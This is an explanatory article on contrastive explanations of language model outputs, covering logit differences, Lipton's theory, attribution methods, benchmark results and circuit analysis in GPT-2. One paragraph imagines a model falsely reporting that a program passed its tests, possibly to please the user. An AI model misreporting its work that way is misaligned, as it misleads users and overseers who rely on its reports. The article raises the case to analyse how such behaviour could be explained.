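# Explaining why a language model produced one token or continuation instead of another

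## What it means to ask why this output instead of that one

A contrastive explanation of a language model is an account of why the model produced one output rather than a stated alternative. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where several writers argued that a "why" question usually implies a "rather than". Researchers applied it to language models because a model chooses each word from tens of thousands of candidates, and asking only "why this word?" doesn't specify which alternative the questioner has in mind.

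The standard example comes from Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". They then scored how much each input word contributed to that output, which is called attribution. Standard attribution methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" takes an "-ing" form here, but it doesn't explain why the model produced "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking", which are also "-ing" forms. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model produced "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" stood out, because dogs seldom cry. When they asked why it produced "barking" instead of "walking", "stop" stood out, because it suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

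*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how the explanation for an output depends on the alternative it is compared with. If a model continues the prompt "Amanda was respected by some" with "waitresses", the word "some" explains why it chose the plural over "waitress", while "respected" explains why it chose a person over "pictures".

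### Logits, probabilities and odds

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. Writing z(A) for the logit of token A,

p(A) = exp(z(A)) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary.

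A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Yin and Neubig call the output under explanation the target and the alternative the foil. Take "barking" as the target and "crying" as the foil, and divide one probability by the other. Both have the same S underneath, so it cancels:

p(target) / p(foil) = exp(z(target) − z(foil)).

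Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log( p(target) / p(foil) ) = z(target) − z(foil).

The right-hand side is the logit difference, which involves only the two tokens being compared. If a change to the model raised the logit of "eating" and no other token, then "barking" and "crying" would both lose probability by the same factor, so their ratio would stay the same. A logit difference of 0 means even odds. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, a difference of 2 about 7.4 to 1, and a difference of 3 about 20 to 1.

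The logit of "barking" means nothing on its own. Adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves every probability the same, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) note in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that softmax fixes logits only up to an added constant. Their method, which explains one token at a time, therefore measures each contribution relative to the average over the vocabulary, in effect using an average token as the foil.

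Probabilities have a different defect, which is that they compress large changes in the model into small ones near 0 and 1. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on models' internal parts, a part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the model Llama 2, shows that taking the logarithm of a single probability does not fix this. A rise from 99% to 99.9999% changes that logarithm by only 0.01, although the logits must have changed a lot to move the log-odds of the token against everything else from 4.6 to 13.8.

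Some researchers use probabilities instead. Feng and colleagues measure preference by subtracting the foil's probability from the target's. A target at 60% and a foil at 6% are then 54 points apart, while a target at 0.6% and a foil at 0.06% are about half a point apart. The target is ten times as likely as the foil in both cases, so the logit difference is identical. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The logit difference suits someone who wants to know what separates two words, but it doesn't show whether both were very unlikely. If neither word had a real chance of being produced, explaining the contrast may not be very useful.

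The logit difference also doesn't show which of the two logits changed. It can grow because the target's logit rose or because the foil's fell, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* cautions. "Dog" might get the same score for raising the logit of "barking" as for lowering the logit of "crying".

### Lipton's fact and foil

The word "foil" and much of the reasoning behind it go back to the philosopher Peter Lipton. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from a causal model, on which we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and not all of them explain it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, for example, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton argues that which causes are explanatory depends on the question, which contrasts a fact that happened with a foil that did not. A good answer cites a causal difference between the two. Specifically,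 to explain why P rather than Q, it must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

In Lipton's stock example, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains the contrast. *Making a Difference*, a later essay by Lipton, adds a practical reason for asking questions this way. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner is given a complete list of the causes. Most of them also keep the engine running, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. An account of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much closer to what a mechanic needs. The same applies when a language model gives a wrong answer, since nearly everything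 that contributed to it would also have contributed to a right one.

The foil also makes the question definite. Asking why Johnson won a race rather than not winning it means asking how things would have been had he lost, and he could have lost in endless ways. Lipton argues that naming the rival who would have won narrows these possibilities and holds fixed whatever the two runners had in common. For a language model, the foil "crying" picks out one token with one score, while "not barking" covers the rest of the vocabulary.

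The condition about a missing "corresponding event" does not carry over to a language model, at least as Lipton first stated it, because it requires two histories to compare, such as Smith's and Jones's. GPT-2 scores "barking" and "crying" in a single computation on a single prompt, so there is no second prompt, one without a dog, to compare. Lipton noticed the same problem with a thermometer. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer where the temperature failed to rise. He left the problem open and suggested that adding a counterfactual element to the condition might fix it.

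Sober illustrates the objection with a coin in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails. One common cause accounts for both the fact and the failure of the foil, without separate histories. The same pattern fits a language model. Only part of Lipton's condition still applies, the requirement that an explanation cite something that made a difference. In a model, that means an input word or internal part with unequal effects on the two logits. Anything that adds 3 to the logits of both "barking" and "crying" leaves their difference unchanged. "From" affects the two almost equally, so it explains little once we ask about a foil. Lipton's observation that a change of foil can turn an explanatory cause into an unexplanatory one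 still holds.

### Preference and the luck of the draw

Here, a model "prefers" one token to another if it gives the first a higher logit. The word implies no liking or intention, and sampling can still produce the other token. Suppose "barking" has a probability of 30% and "crying" 3%. The logit difference is 2.3 in favour of "barking", yet one in eleven of the runs that end in either word will end in "crying". The prompt favours "barking" in those runs too, and "crying" appears because of the random draw. Someone who sees only one such run and asks what in the prompt made the model choose "crying" over "barking" is therefore looking for a cause that does not exist.

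Philosophers disagree about whether we can explain why a chance process produced one outcome rather than another. Lewis takes the strictest view in *Causal Explanation*, where he holds that a contrastive question asks for features of the actual history that would have been missing had the alternative occurred. A chance process has no such features, because the same history could have led to either outcome. So on his view we can explain a chance event, but never why it happened rather than another, however lopsided the probabilities were. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise, because anyone who allows explanations of chance events must allow contrastive ones too.

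Sober's position is between those two views. On his account, a cause can explain why E rather than A only if it makes E more probable than A. A fair coin does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails, and neither does a coin biased towards tails. In another of his examples, somebody draws a green ball from an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red ones. The urn's contents explain why the ball was green rather than purple, since there were no purple balls, but not why it was green rather than red. Applied to tokens, Sober's condition requires a positive logit difference between the token produced and the alternative. The prompt therefore cannot explain why the model produced the less likely "crying" rather than "barking", but it may well explain why it produced "crying" rather than "cry", which is the wrong form of the verb.

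Much of the dispute goes away if we explain only the scores, not the random draw. The prompt and the model's weights determine the logits, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Even Lewis could accept an explanation of why "barking" scored 2.3 higher than "crying". He would reject only an explanation of why this particular run produced "barking" instead of "crying". Contrastive attribution explains the difference in scores, and a careful report of its results doesn't claim to explain the draw.

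The sampler's settings determine how often the output differs from the token with the highest logit, which is the model's first preference. Many samplers first divide every logit by a number called the temperature. This changes the odds between tokens but not their order. A logit difference of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and about 1.6 to 1 at temperature 2. At the limit of temperature zero, which researchers call greedy decoding, the sampler always takes the token with the highest logit.

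Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used greedy decoding when they collected wrong answers to explain. This removes the randomness of sampling, but greedy decoding always picks the top token, however narrow its lead. Storing a model's numbers in a coarser format can shift logit differences by about 0.5, enough to reverse a narrow lead. Tan and colleagues therefore kept only cases where the wrong token's logit exceeded the alternative's by more than 1. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but some threshold seems necessary if the explanation is to describe a preference rather than a rounding error.

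### Influence, change and motive

People who ask why a model wrote one thing instead of another may want any of several answers. Contrastive attribution identifies which parts of the actual input favoured the target over the foil. Counterfactual explanation, in Yin and Neubig's usage, identifies changes to the input that would make the foil more likely than the target. Some researchers call counterfactual explanations contrastive as well.

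*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes a system that searches for a small, fluent edit to a text that changes a model's answer to a chosen alternative. In one example, the writer of a letter promised to meet Ann and her children at the train station, and the model answered that they would travel "by train". To change the answer to "on foot", the system rewrote the sentence so that the writer would meet Ann "at your home on foot". The edit is informative, but half of it consists of words that were not in the letter. Attribution over the original words could not have found them, because it only divides credit among words already in the text.

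The two can also differ on words that were present. If "barking" leads by 6 points and "dog" accounts for 2 of them, "dog" influenced the result, but subtracting its 2 points would still leave "barking" ahead by 4. Deleting the word might not reduce the lead by 2, since the model would then be processing a different sentence. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that an internal part of a model can contribute a good deal to an output that would have been the same without it.

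An explanation that cites a motive also implies predictions about other situations. Sober borrows the example of the bank robber Willy Sutton. One explanation of why Sutton robbed a bank rather than a candy store is that he believed the bank had more money and wanted as much as he could get. If that is right, he should change his plans if he learns that the money has been moved to the candy store.

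Suppose a language model writes that a program passed its tests when it failed them, and an attribution gives the highest score to the user's remark "I really need this to work". Suppose the model also reports the failure when the remark is removed. The remark then influenced the false report, and the report depended on it. Perhaps the model wrote the false report to please the user. But it may instead have learned from training text that good news tends to follow such remarks, without having any aim. Both explanations fit the attribution and the edited prompt equally well. They predict different reports for a user who hopes for a failure, say because it would confirm a bug she has been hunting for a week. A model that aims to please should then report failures readily, even when the tests passed.

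## Attributing the preference to words in the input

For a contrastive explanation, an attribution method divides the logit difference between the target and the foil among the input words. The table below shows this with invented figures for the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", assuming that words not listed contribute nothing.

| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
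|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| from | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

"From" contributes 4.0 of the 7.0 points in the logit of "barking", so an ordinary attribution would rank it first. But it contributes almost as much to "crying" and "walking", so its effect nearly cancels when we subtract either word's logit from that of "barking". "Barking" leads "crying" by 1.9 points, or odds of 6.7 to 1, and "dog" accounts for 1.7 of those points. It leads "walking" by 1.6 points, or odds of 5.0 to 1, and "stop" accounts for 1.5 of those points. A third of that 1.5 comes from "stop" lowering the logit of "walking".

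Subtracting columns like this is valid for any method that is linear in the output, meaning that its attribution for the difference between two outputs equals the difference between its attributions for each. Gradient times input, input erasure, integrated gradients and AttnLRP are linear, but gradient norm is not. For the linear methods, a contrastive explanation removes what the ordinary explanations for the two tokens share and adds no new information.

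Subtracting one token's score from the other's can also magnify errors. Suppose a method overestimated the contribution of "from" to "barking" by 0.2 and underestimated its contribution to "crying" by 0.2. Each error is about 5% of that token's score, but the contrastive score would be 0.5 instead of 0.1. Errors that affect both tokens equally cancel out.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

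A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Here, x(i) is the embedding of token i, and d is the logit difference, z(target) − z(foil). The gradient of d with respect to x(i), written g(i), measures how fast d would change if each number in x(i) were increased slightly on its own.

Contrastive gradient norm adds up the sizes of these rates, ignoring their signs:

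score(i) = sum over k of |g(i,k)|, where k runs over the numbers in the embedding.

A high score means that small changes to the word's embedding would change the preference a lot. Because the score has no sign, it doesn't show whether the word favoured the target or the foil. Ignoring signs also makes the method non-linear, so we have to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the gradient is (3, −1) for the target's logit and (3, 1) for the foil's. Both have an L1 norm of 4, so subtracting the norms gives 0, but the gradient of the logit difference is (0, −2), which has a norm of 2.

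Contrastive gradient times input multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding:

score(i) = sum over k of g(i,k) × x(i,k).

This estimates how much the preference would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the gradient stayed constant. A word with a positive score favours the target, and one with a negative score favours the foil. Both gradient methods need only one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every word at once.

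The assumption of a constant gradient is often wrong. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the input would alter the output. Gradients in large models are also noisy. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributes the problem mainly to attention heads, which move information between words, and to LayerNorm, which rescales a model's internal numbers.

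The noise can be severe. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 29,000 samples in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They explained the logit difference between the singular and plural verb and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. With gradient times input on GPT-2 XL, the subject was among them 32% of the time, compared with 28% for random scores.

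### Input erasure

Erasure measures the effect of a word by removing it and running the model again:

score(i) = d(full input) − d(input without word i).

Yin and Neubig remove a word by setting its embedding to zero. This takes one extra forward pass per word, or 1,001 passes in total for a 1,000-word prompt. But each pass produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so the same passes work for any number of foils, whereas gradient methods need another backward pass for each new foil.

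Erasure measures an actual change in the output, but its scores may not add up to the preference. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. Setting any one of them to zero removes the whole 24, so each gets a score of 24 and the scores total 72. Repetition can instead make the scores too low. If a prompt mentions twice that the animal is a dog, erasing either mention may change very little, and both could score near zero even though the model relied on them. A blank embedding is also an unusual input, so some of the measured change may be a reaction to the blank rather than to the loss of the word.

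### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with the changing gradient by averaging it along a path. The user picks a baseline input, often one with every embedding set to zero, and moves from it to the real input in small steps, computing the gradient at each step. Writing b for the baseline,

score(i) = sum over k of (x(i,k) − b(i,k)) × the average of g(i,k) along the path.

Suppose the preference rises one for one with an input number until the number reaches 1, then stays flat. At 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives a score of 0. On the path from 0 to 2, however, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the preference.

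With enough steps, the scores add up to d(input) − d(baseline), so they explain the preference only relative to the baseline. If the blank prompt already favoured "barking" over "crying" by 1 point, the scores in the invented example would total 0.9, not 1.9. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because the choice of baseline can greatly affect the result, and users normally have no correct answer to tune it against. The method also needs a backward pass for every step, so 50 steps take roughly 50 times as much computation as gradient times input.

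### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and passes shares of it back through the model one layer at a time. These shares are called relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for the operations in a transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use. For a contrastive explanation, as in the work of Tan and colleagues on benchmark errors, the relevance at the output is the logit difference. The rules for passing it back are:

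- Where a layer computes weighted sums, each sum's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they added. If 4 and 2 add up to 6, and the 6 has a relevance of 3, the inputs get 2 and 1.
- Where a function changes one number at a time, the relevance passes through unchanged. Normalisation layers, such as LayerNorm, get the same treatment.
- Where the model multiplies two numbers, each gets half of the relevance.
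- Where attention uses a softmax to turn scores into weights, input i gets x(i) × (R(i) − s(i) × the sum of all R). Here x(i) is the score, s(i) is the resulting weight and R(i) is the relevance arriving at that weight.

A word's attribution is the total relevance that reaches its embedding. AttnLRP is linear because each rule multiplies the incoming relevance by numbers that the forward pass has already fixed. The total relevance across a layer stays roughly constant from one layer to the next, although the softmax rule and biases (constants that layers add) absorb some of it. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing LRP methods also lose the relevance belonging to the part of a transformer that encodes word positions, because they ignore that part.

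AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a gradient method. Arras and colleagues show that it is equivalent to gradient times input on a model whose layers have been adjusted to give the same outputs but different gradients. The adjustment makes the scores much more accurate. Achtibat and colleagues replaced input words in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two effects on the output. On Llama 2 7B predicting words from Wikipedia, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients, 0.18 for gradient times input and −0.07 for random scores.

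In the verb agreement test, AttnLRP put the subject among the top two tokens 88% of the time on Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 37% for gradient times input. On GPT-2 small, the figure was 71% for AttnLRP and 87% for ALTI-Logit, a different decomposition method. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

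AttnLRP's scores can also depend on details of the calculation that don't affect the result. You et al. demonstrate this with the same product of 2, 3 and 4. If the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, the halving rule gives 12 to the 4, and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each. The function and its output are identical, but the input rated most important changes from the 4 to the 2. Erasure and integrated gradients don't have this problem.

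### Tests on English grammar

Yin and Neubig introduced the contrastive versions of gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure. They first tested whether the scores identified the word that determines which continuation is grammatical. They took their sentences from BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair breaks a rule of English. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, the pronoun has to match "Katherine", so an explanation of why a model preferred "herself" to "himself" should give "Katherine" a high score.

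They chose 12 of the sets, published scores for 11, and ran the tests on GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if the deciding word ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. The averages over the 11 sets are as follows:

| Model and method | Ordinary | Contrastive | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
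| GPT-2, erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| GPT-Neo, gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-Neo, erasure | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Contrast helped in every row, but on GPT-Neo it only brought gradient times input up to the level of random scores. Random scores do fairly well here because many sentences have only a few words before the one being predicted.

With gradient times input on GPT-2, the contrastive version did better on seven sets and worse on four. In those four, the deciding word nearly always came directly before the predicted one, as in "this mouse", where "this" rules out "mice". On the "this mouse" set, the ordinary version scored 0.98 and the contrastive version 0.51. When an adjective separated the two words, as in "this upset child", the ordinary version scored 0.35 and the contrastive version 0.45.

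The likely reason is that ordinary gradient times input tends to favour the last word whatever the question, so it scores nearly perfectly when the last word is the right answer and badly otherwise. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods the advantage of contrast grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction, which is encouraging for longer prompts, where the relevant words are often far back.

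### Predicting what GPT-2 will say

Their other test measured simulatability, or how well an explanation helps people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 preferred. Half of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, and half were pairs that GPT-2 often confuses. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 pairs, making 4,000 judgements, or 800 for each of five conditions. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so students couldn't do well just by choosing the correct word.

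| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Judgements in which students found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The gains from contrast are very small. Out of 800 judgements per condition, 13 more were correct with gradient times input and 12 more with erasure. If we treat the judgements as independent, each comparison has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than either gain. Yin and Neubig's statistical model, which allowed for differences between students and between word pairs, gave an overall effect of 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance.

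The source of the gain is also unclear. In the raw percentages, contrast helped mainly when GPT-2 was wrong, raising the students' accuracy from 49.8% to 52.3% with gradient times input and from 47.3% to 52.3% with erasure. In the fitted model, however, contrast helped when GPT-2 was right and not when it was wrong. Even with contrast, the students did little better than chance on the cases GPT-2 got wrong, which matter most to people trying to understand a model's mistakes.

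Perceived usefulness increased more, especially for erasure, where it rose by 18 points. But students' accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so they apparently liked the contrastive explanations more than they benefited from them.

The gains may be small because contrast adds little, or because the underlying scores were too noisy for contrast to help. The verb agreement results suggest noise, since gradient times input barely beat random scores on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the same size Yin and Neubig used. Repeating their study with a more accurate method would help show which explanation is right.

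### Do people explain contrastively?

One argument for contrastive methods is that people themselves explain things by contrast. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) takes this view, and it applied contrastive explanation to text classifiers before Yin and Neubig applied it to language models. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about people in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. They asked annotators to mark the words that explained the person's occupation in 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Some annotators had to explain why the person was a nurse, for example, while others had to explain why the person was a nurse rather than a physician.

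Annotators marked 4 words on average when asked the contrastive question and 8 when asked the non-contrastive one. But annotators given different questions agreed with each other about as well as annotators given the same question. Eberle and colleagues also compared the human choices with attributions from three models, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. Contrastive and ordinary attributions matched the human choices about equally well, whichever question the annotators had answered. Eberle and colleagues concluded that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

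This is evidence against the claim that contrastive attributions are closer to human explanations, at least for classifiers, but it is weaker evidence about next-word prediction. With two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so subtracting the foil's scores leaves the ranking almost unchanged. Eberle and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between contrastive and non-contrastive attributions in two-way sentiment tasks. With five occupations, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which generates its answer as text. A language model's candidates share a lot of grammatical evidence, like the 4 points from "from", so subtracting the foil's scores removes more. Eberle and colleagues also suggest that contrast is most useful for generative models.

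### Newer methods and the foil

Newer attribution methods don't necessarily handle a foil. HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, scores a word's influence on a single target token:

score(i) = M(i) × (0.5 × S(i) + 0.5 × I(i)).

M(i) is the word's share of the information that attention carries to the position of the prediction. S(i) measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is zero. I(i) measures how much masking the word changes the whole next-token distribution.

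HETA scored 10.3 on a faithfulness measure in a test of GPT-J with long-range dependencies, and the next best method scored 2.05. But HETA is slower and needs more memory, and Pramanik and colleagues computed the curvature in only the last six layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

HETA has no term for a foil, and its scores are never negative, so it can't show that a word favoured the alternative. Subtracting a foil's score from the target's wouldn't fix this, because I(i) is the same for both tokens and cancels, leaving mostly a difference in curvature, which isn't a share of the logit difference. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also reports its best results for methods that explain the whole distribution. These methods beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings, but they don't separate one candidate from another.

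Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response with and without knowledge of one prompt token:

score(i) = log( P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with token i unknown) ).

One method treats a token as unknown by averaging over every token that could take its place, weighting each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. This avoids the blank that erasure leaves. It takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process every token in the vocabulary at every position. The reported tests cover only seven prompts and eight models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

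Their score has no foil either, but subtracting a foil's score from the target's adds one. The result is the log-odds of target against foil with the input token known, minus the same log-odds with it unknown. In an invented example, the target "barking" has a probability of 30% and the foil "crying" 3%. If the word "dog" were unknown, they would have 15.5% and 14.5%. The scores for "dog" are then 0.66 for "barking" and −1.58 for "crying", so "dog" moved the log-odds towards "barking" by 2.24.

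### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it agrees with what people would say, and faithful if it matches what the model relied on. An explanation can have one property without the other. In the biographies, annotators never marked gendered words, but Eberle and colleagues found such words among the highest-scoring ones in the models' attributions, particularly for nurses and surgeons. If a classifier used "she" as evidence that someone was a nurse, a faithful explanation should include that word, and it would score lower on plausibility as a result.

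The grammar tests have the same weakness. In "the keys on the tables are", the subject is "keys", but a model could get the verb right by copying the plural from "tables". An attribution that highlighted "tables" would then be faithful, but the test would count it as a mistake. The HETA paper also introduces a test based on evidence labelled by two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking. High scores on this test show that attributions agree with the labels, but don't show that they reflect the computation inside the model under study.

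Tests that remove words and measure the output come closer to measuring faithfulness, but they don't always agree. You et al. compared AttnLRP with an older version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants. The older version's scores better matched the effects of erasing single words on the model BERT, but AttnLRP does better when researchers remove or insert many words in order of their scores.

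A removal test for a contrastive explanation also has to measure the logit difference. In the invented example, removing "from" would lower the logit of "barking" by 4.0 and that of "crying" by 3.9. If the test tracked only "barking", the contrastive explanation would seem to omit the most important word, even though removing that word would hardly change the preference.

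## Attributing the preference to components inside the model

Scores for input words show which words favoured the target, but not how the model used them. To find that out, researchers divide the same logit difference among the model's internal components. This is relatively simple because a transformer builds its output by addition.

For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts out as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it twice. The attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's list separately and adds the result. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLPs add to the list. Leaving out some constants, the final list at the last token of the prompt is

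r = embedding + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs.

### Direct logit attribution

Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, u. The token's logit is the dot product of r and u: the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The logit difference is therefore

d = r · (u(target) − u(foil)).

Since r is a sum, d is a sum too. A component that added the list c to the stream contributed

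contribution(c) = c · (u(target) − u(foil)).

This calculation is called direct logit attribution. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the output vectors are (2, 1) for "barking" and (1, 1) for "crying". A head that adds (3, 5) raises the logit of "barking" by 11 and that of "crying" by 8, so it contributes 3 to the difference. The 5 raises both logits equally, so it cancels out of the difference. The method is "direct" because it counts only what a component adds to the final sum, not its effect on later heads and MLPs.

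The final normalisation complicates this. Before computing the logits, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the numbers in r, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds learned constants. The standard deviation depends on all the components together, so it can't be divided among them. Chen and colleagues fix it at its value in the actual run. The contributions then add up to the logit difference for that run, apart from the effect of the constants, but they don't predict what would happen if a component were removed. Suppose the contributions total 8 before the division and the standard deviation is 2, which gives a logit difference of 4. A component that contributes nothing to that total may still increase the standard deviation. If removing it lowered the standard deviation to 1.6, the logit difference would rise to 5.

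### From components back to words

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents ALTI-Logit, a method that traces these contributions back to the input words. ALTI-Logit beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 small in the verb agreement test by Arras and colleagues.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token so far, so its contribution can be split by position. But by the middle of the model, the stream at each position also contains information from other words. ALTI-Logit estimates these mixtures layer by layer and uses them to divide the credit among the words. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, the model predicts "time", and the streams at two positions contribute 10 and 4 points to its logit. The word "upon" accounts for half of the first stream and a quarter of the second, so it gets 5 +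 1 = 6 points. For a contrastive explanation, they subtract a word's score for the foil from its score for the target.

They tested the method on grammatical contrasts like those of Yin and Neubig and on a task about people's names. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks (1 is perfect) for contrastive scores on GPT-2 small.

| Test | Average distance to deciding word, in tokens | ALTI-Logit | ALTI-Logit without mixing | Erasure | Gradient norm | Random |
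|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural noun after "this" or "these" | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| "Also" rather than "ever" after "even" | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| "A report about the Impressionists has", not "have" | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Verb far from its subject | 16.4 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

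Accounting for mixing helps most when a verb is some distance from its subject, and hurts when the deciding word is next to the prediction. On the "even" test, ALTI-Logit did worse than random scores, but it did better than random on the larger GPT-2 XL (0.71 against 0.59). Ferrando and colleagues also found that the deciding words tended to contribute less when GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong form, which suggests one way such errors arise.

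ALTI-Logit scores only what the attention layers add to the logit difference, not what the MLPs add at the last position, so its scores may not sum to the full difference. The MLPs' contribution can matter. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a single MLP neuron that favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies".

### Mary or John

The names task, called indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to trace a whole behaviour through a language model. The paper tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". With the correct name as the target and the other name as the foil, the logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave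 the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. The gap probably arises because another word, such as "the", often outranks both names without affecting the logit difference between them.

Wang and colleagues traced the preference to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Three Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both from zero) then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They directly raise the logit difference, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 directly lower it by writing the opposite of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these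 last two heads limit the model's confidence, which would reduce the training penalty for wrong predictions.

Ablating every head outside the circuit, by replacing its output with its average over prompts with unrelated names, left the logit difference at 87% of its original size. The MLPs were not ablated. The circuit is still incomplete, since a search found groups of heads that, when ablated in both the circuit and the full model, left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

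Part of the preference does not depend on the prompt. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that the constants in GPT-2 small's final normalisation favour "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, perhaps because "John" is the more common word. This effect is a third of the logit difference in his example. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the two names swapped cancels it.

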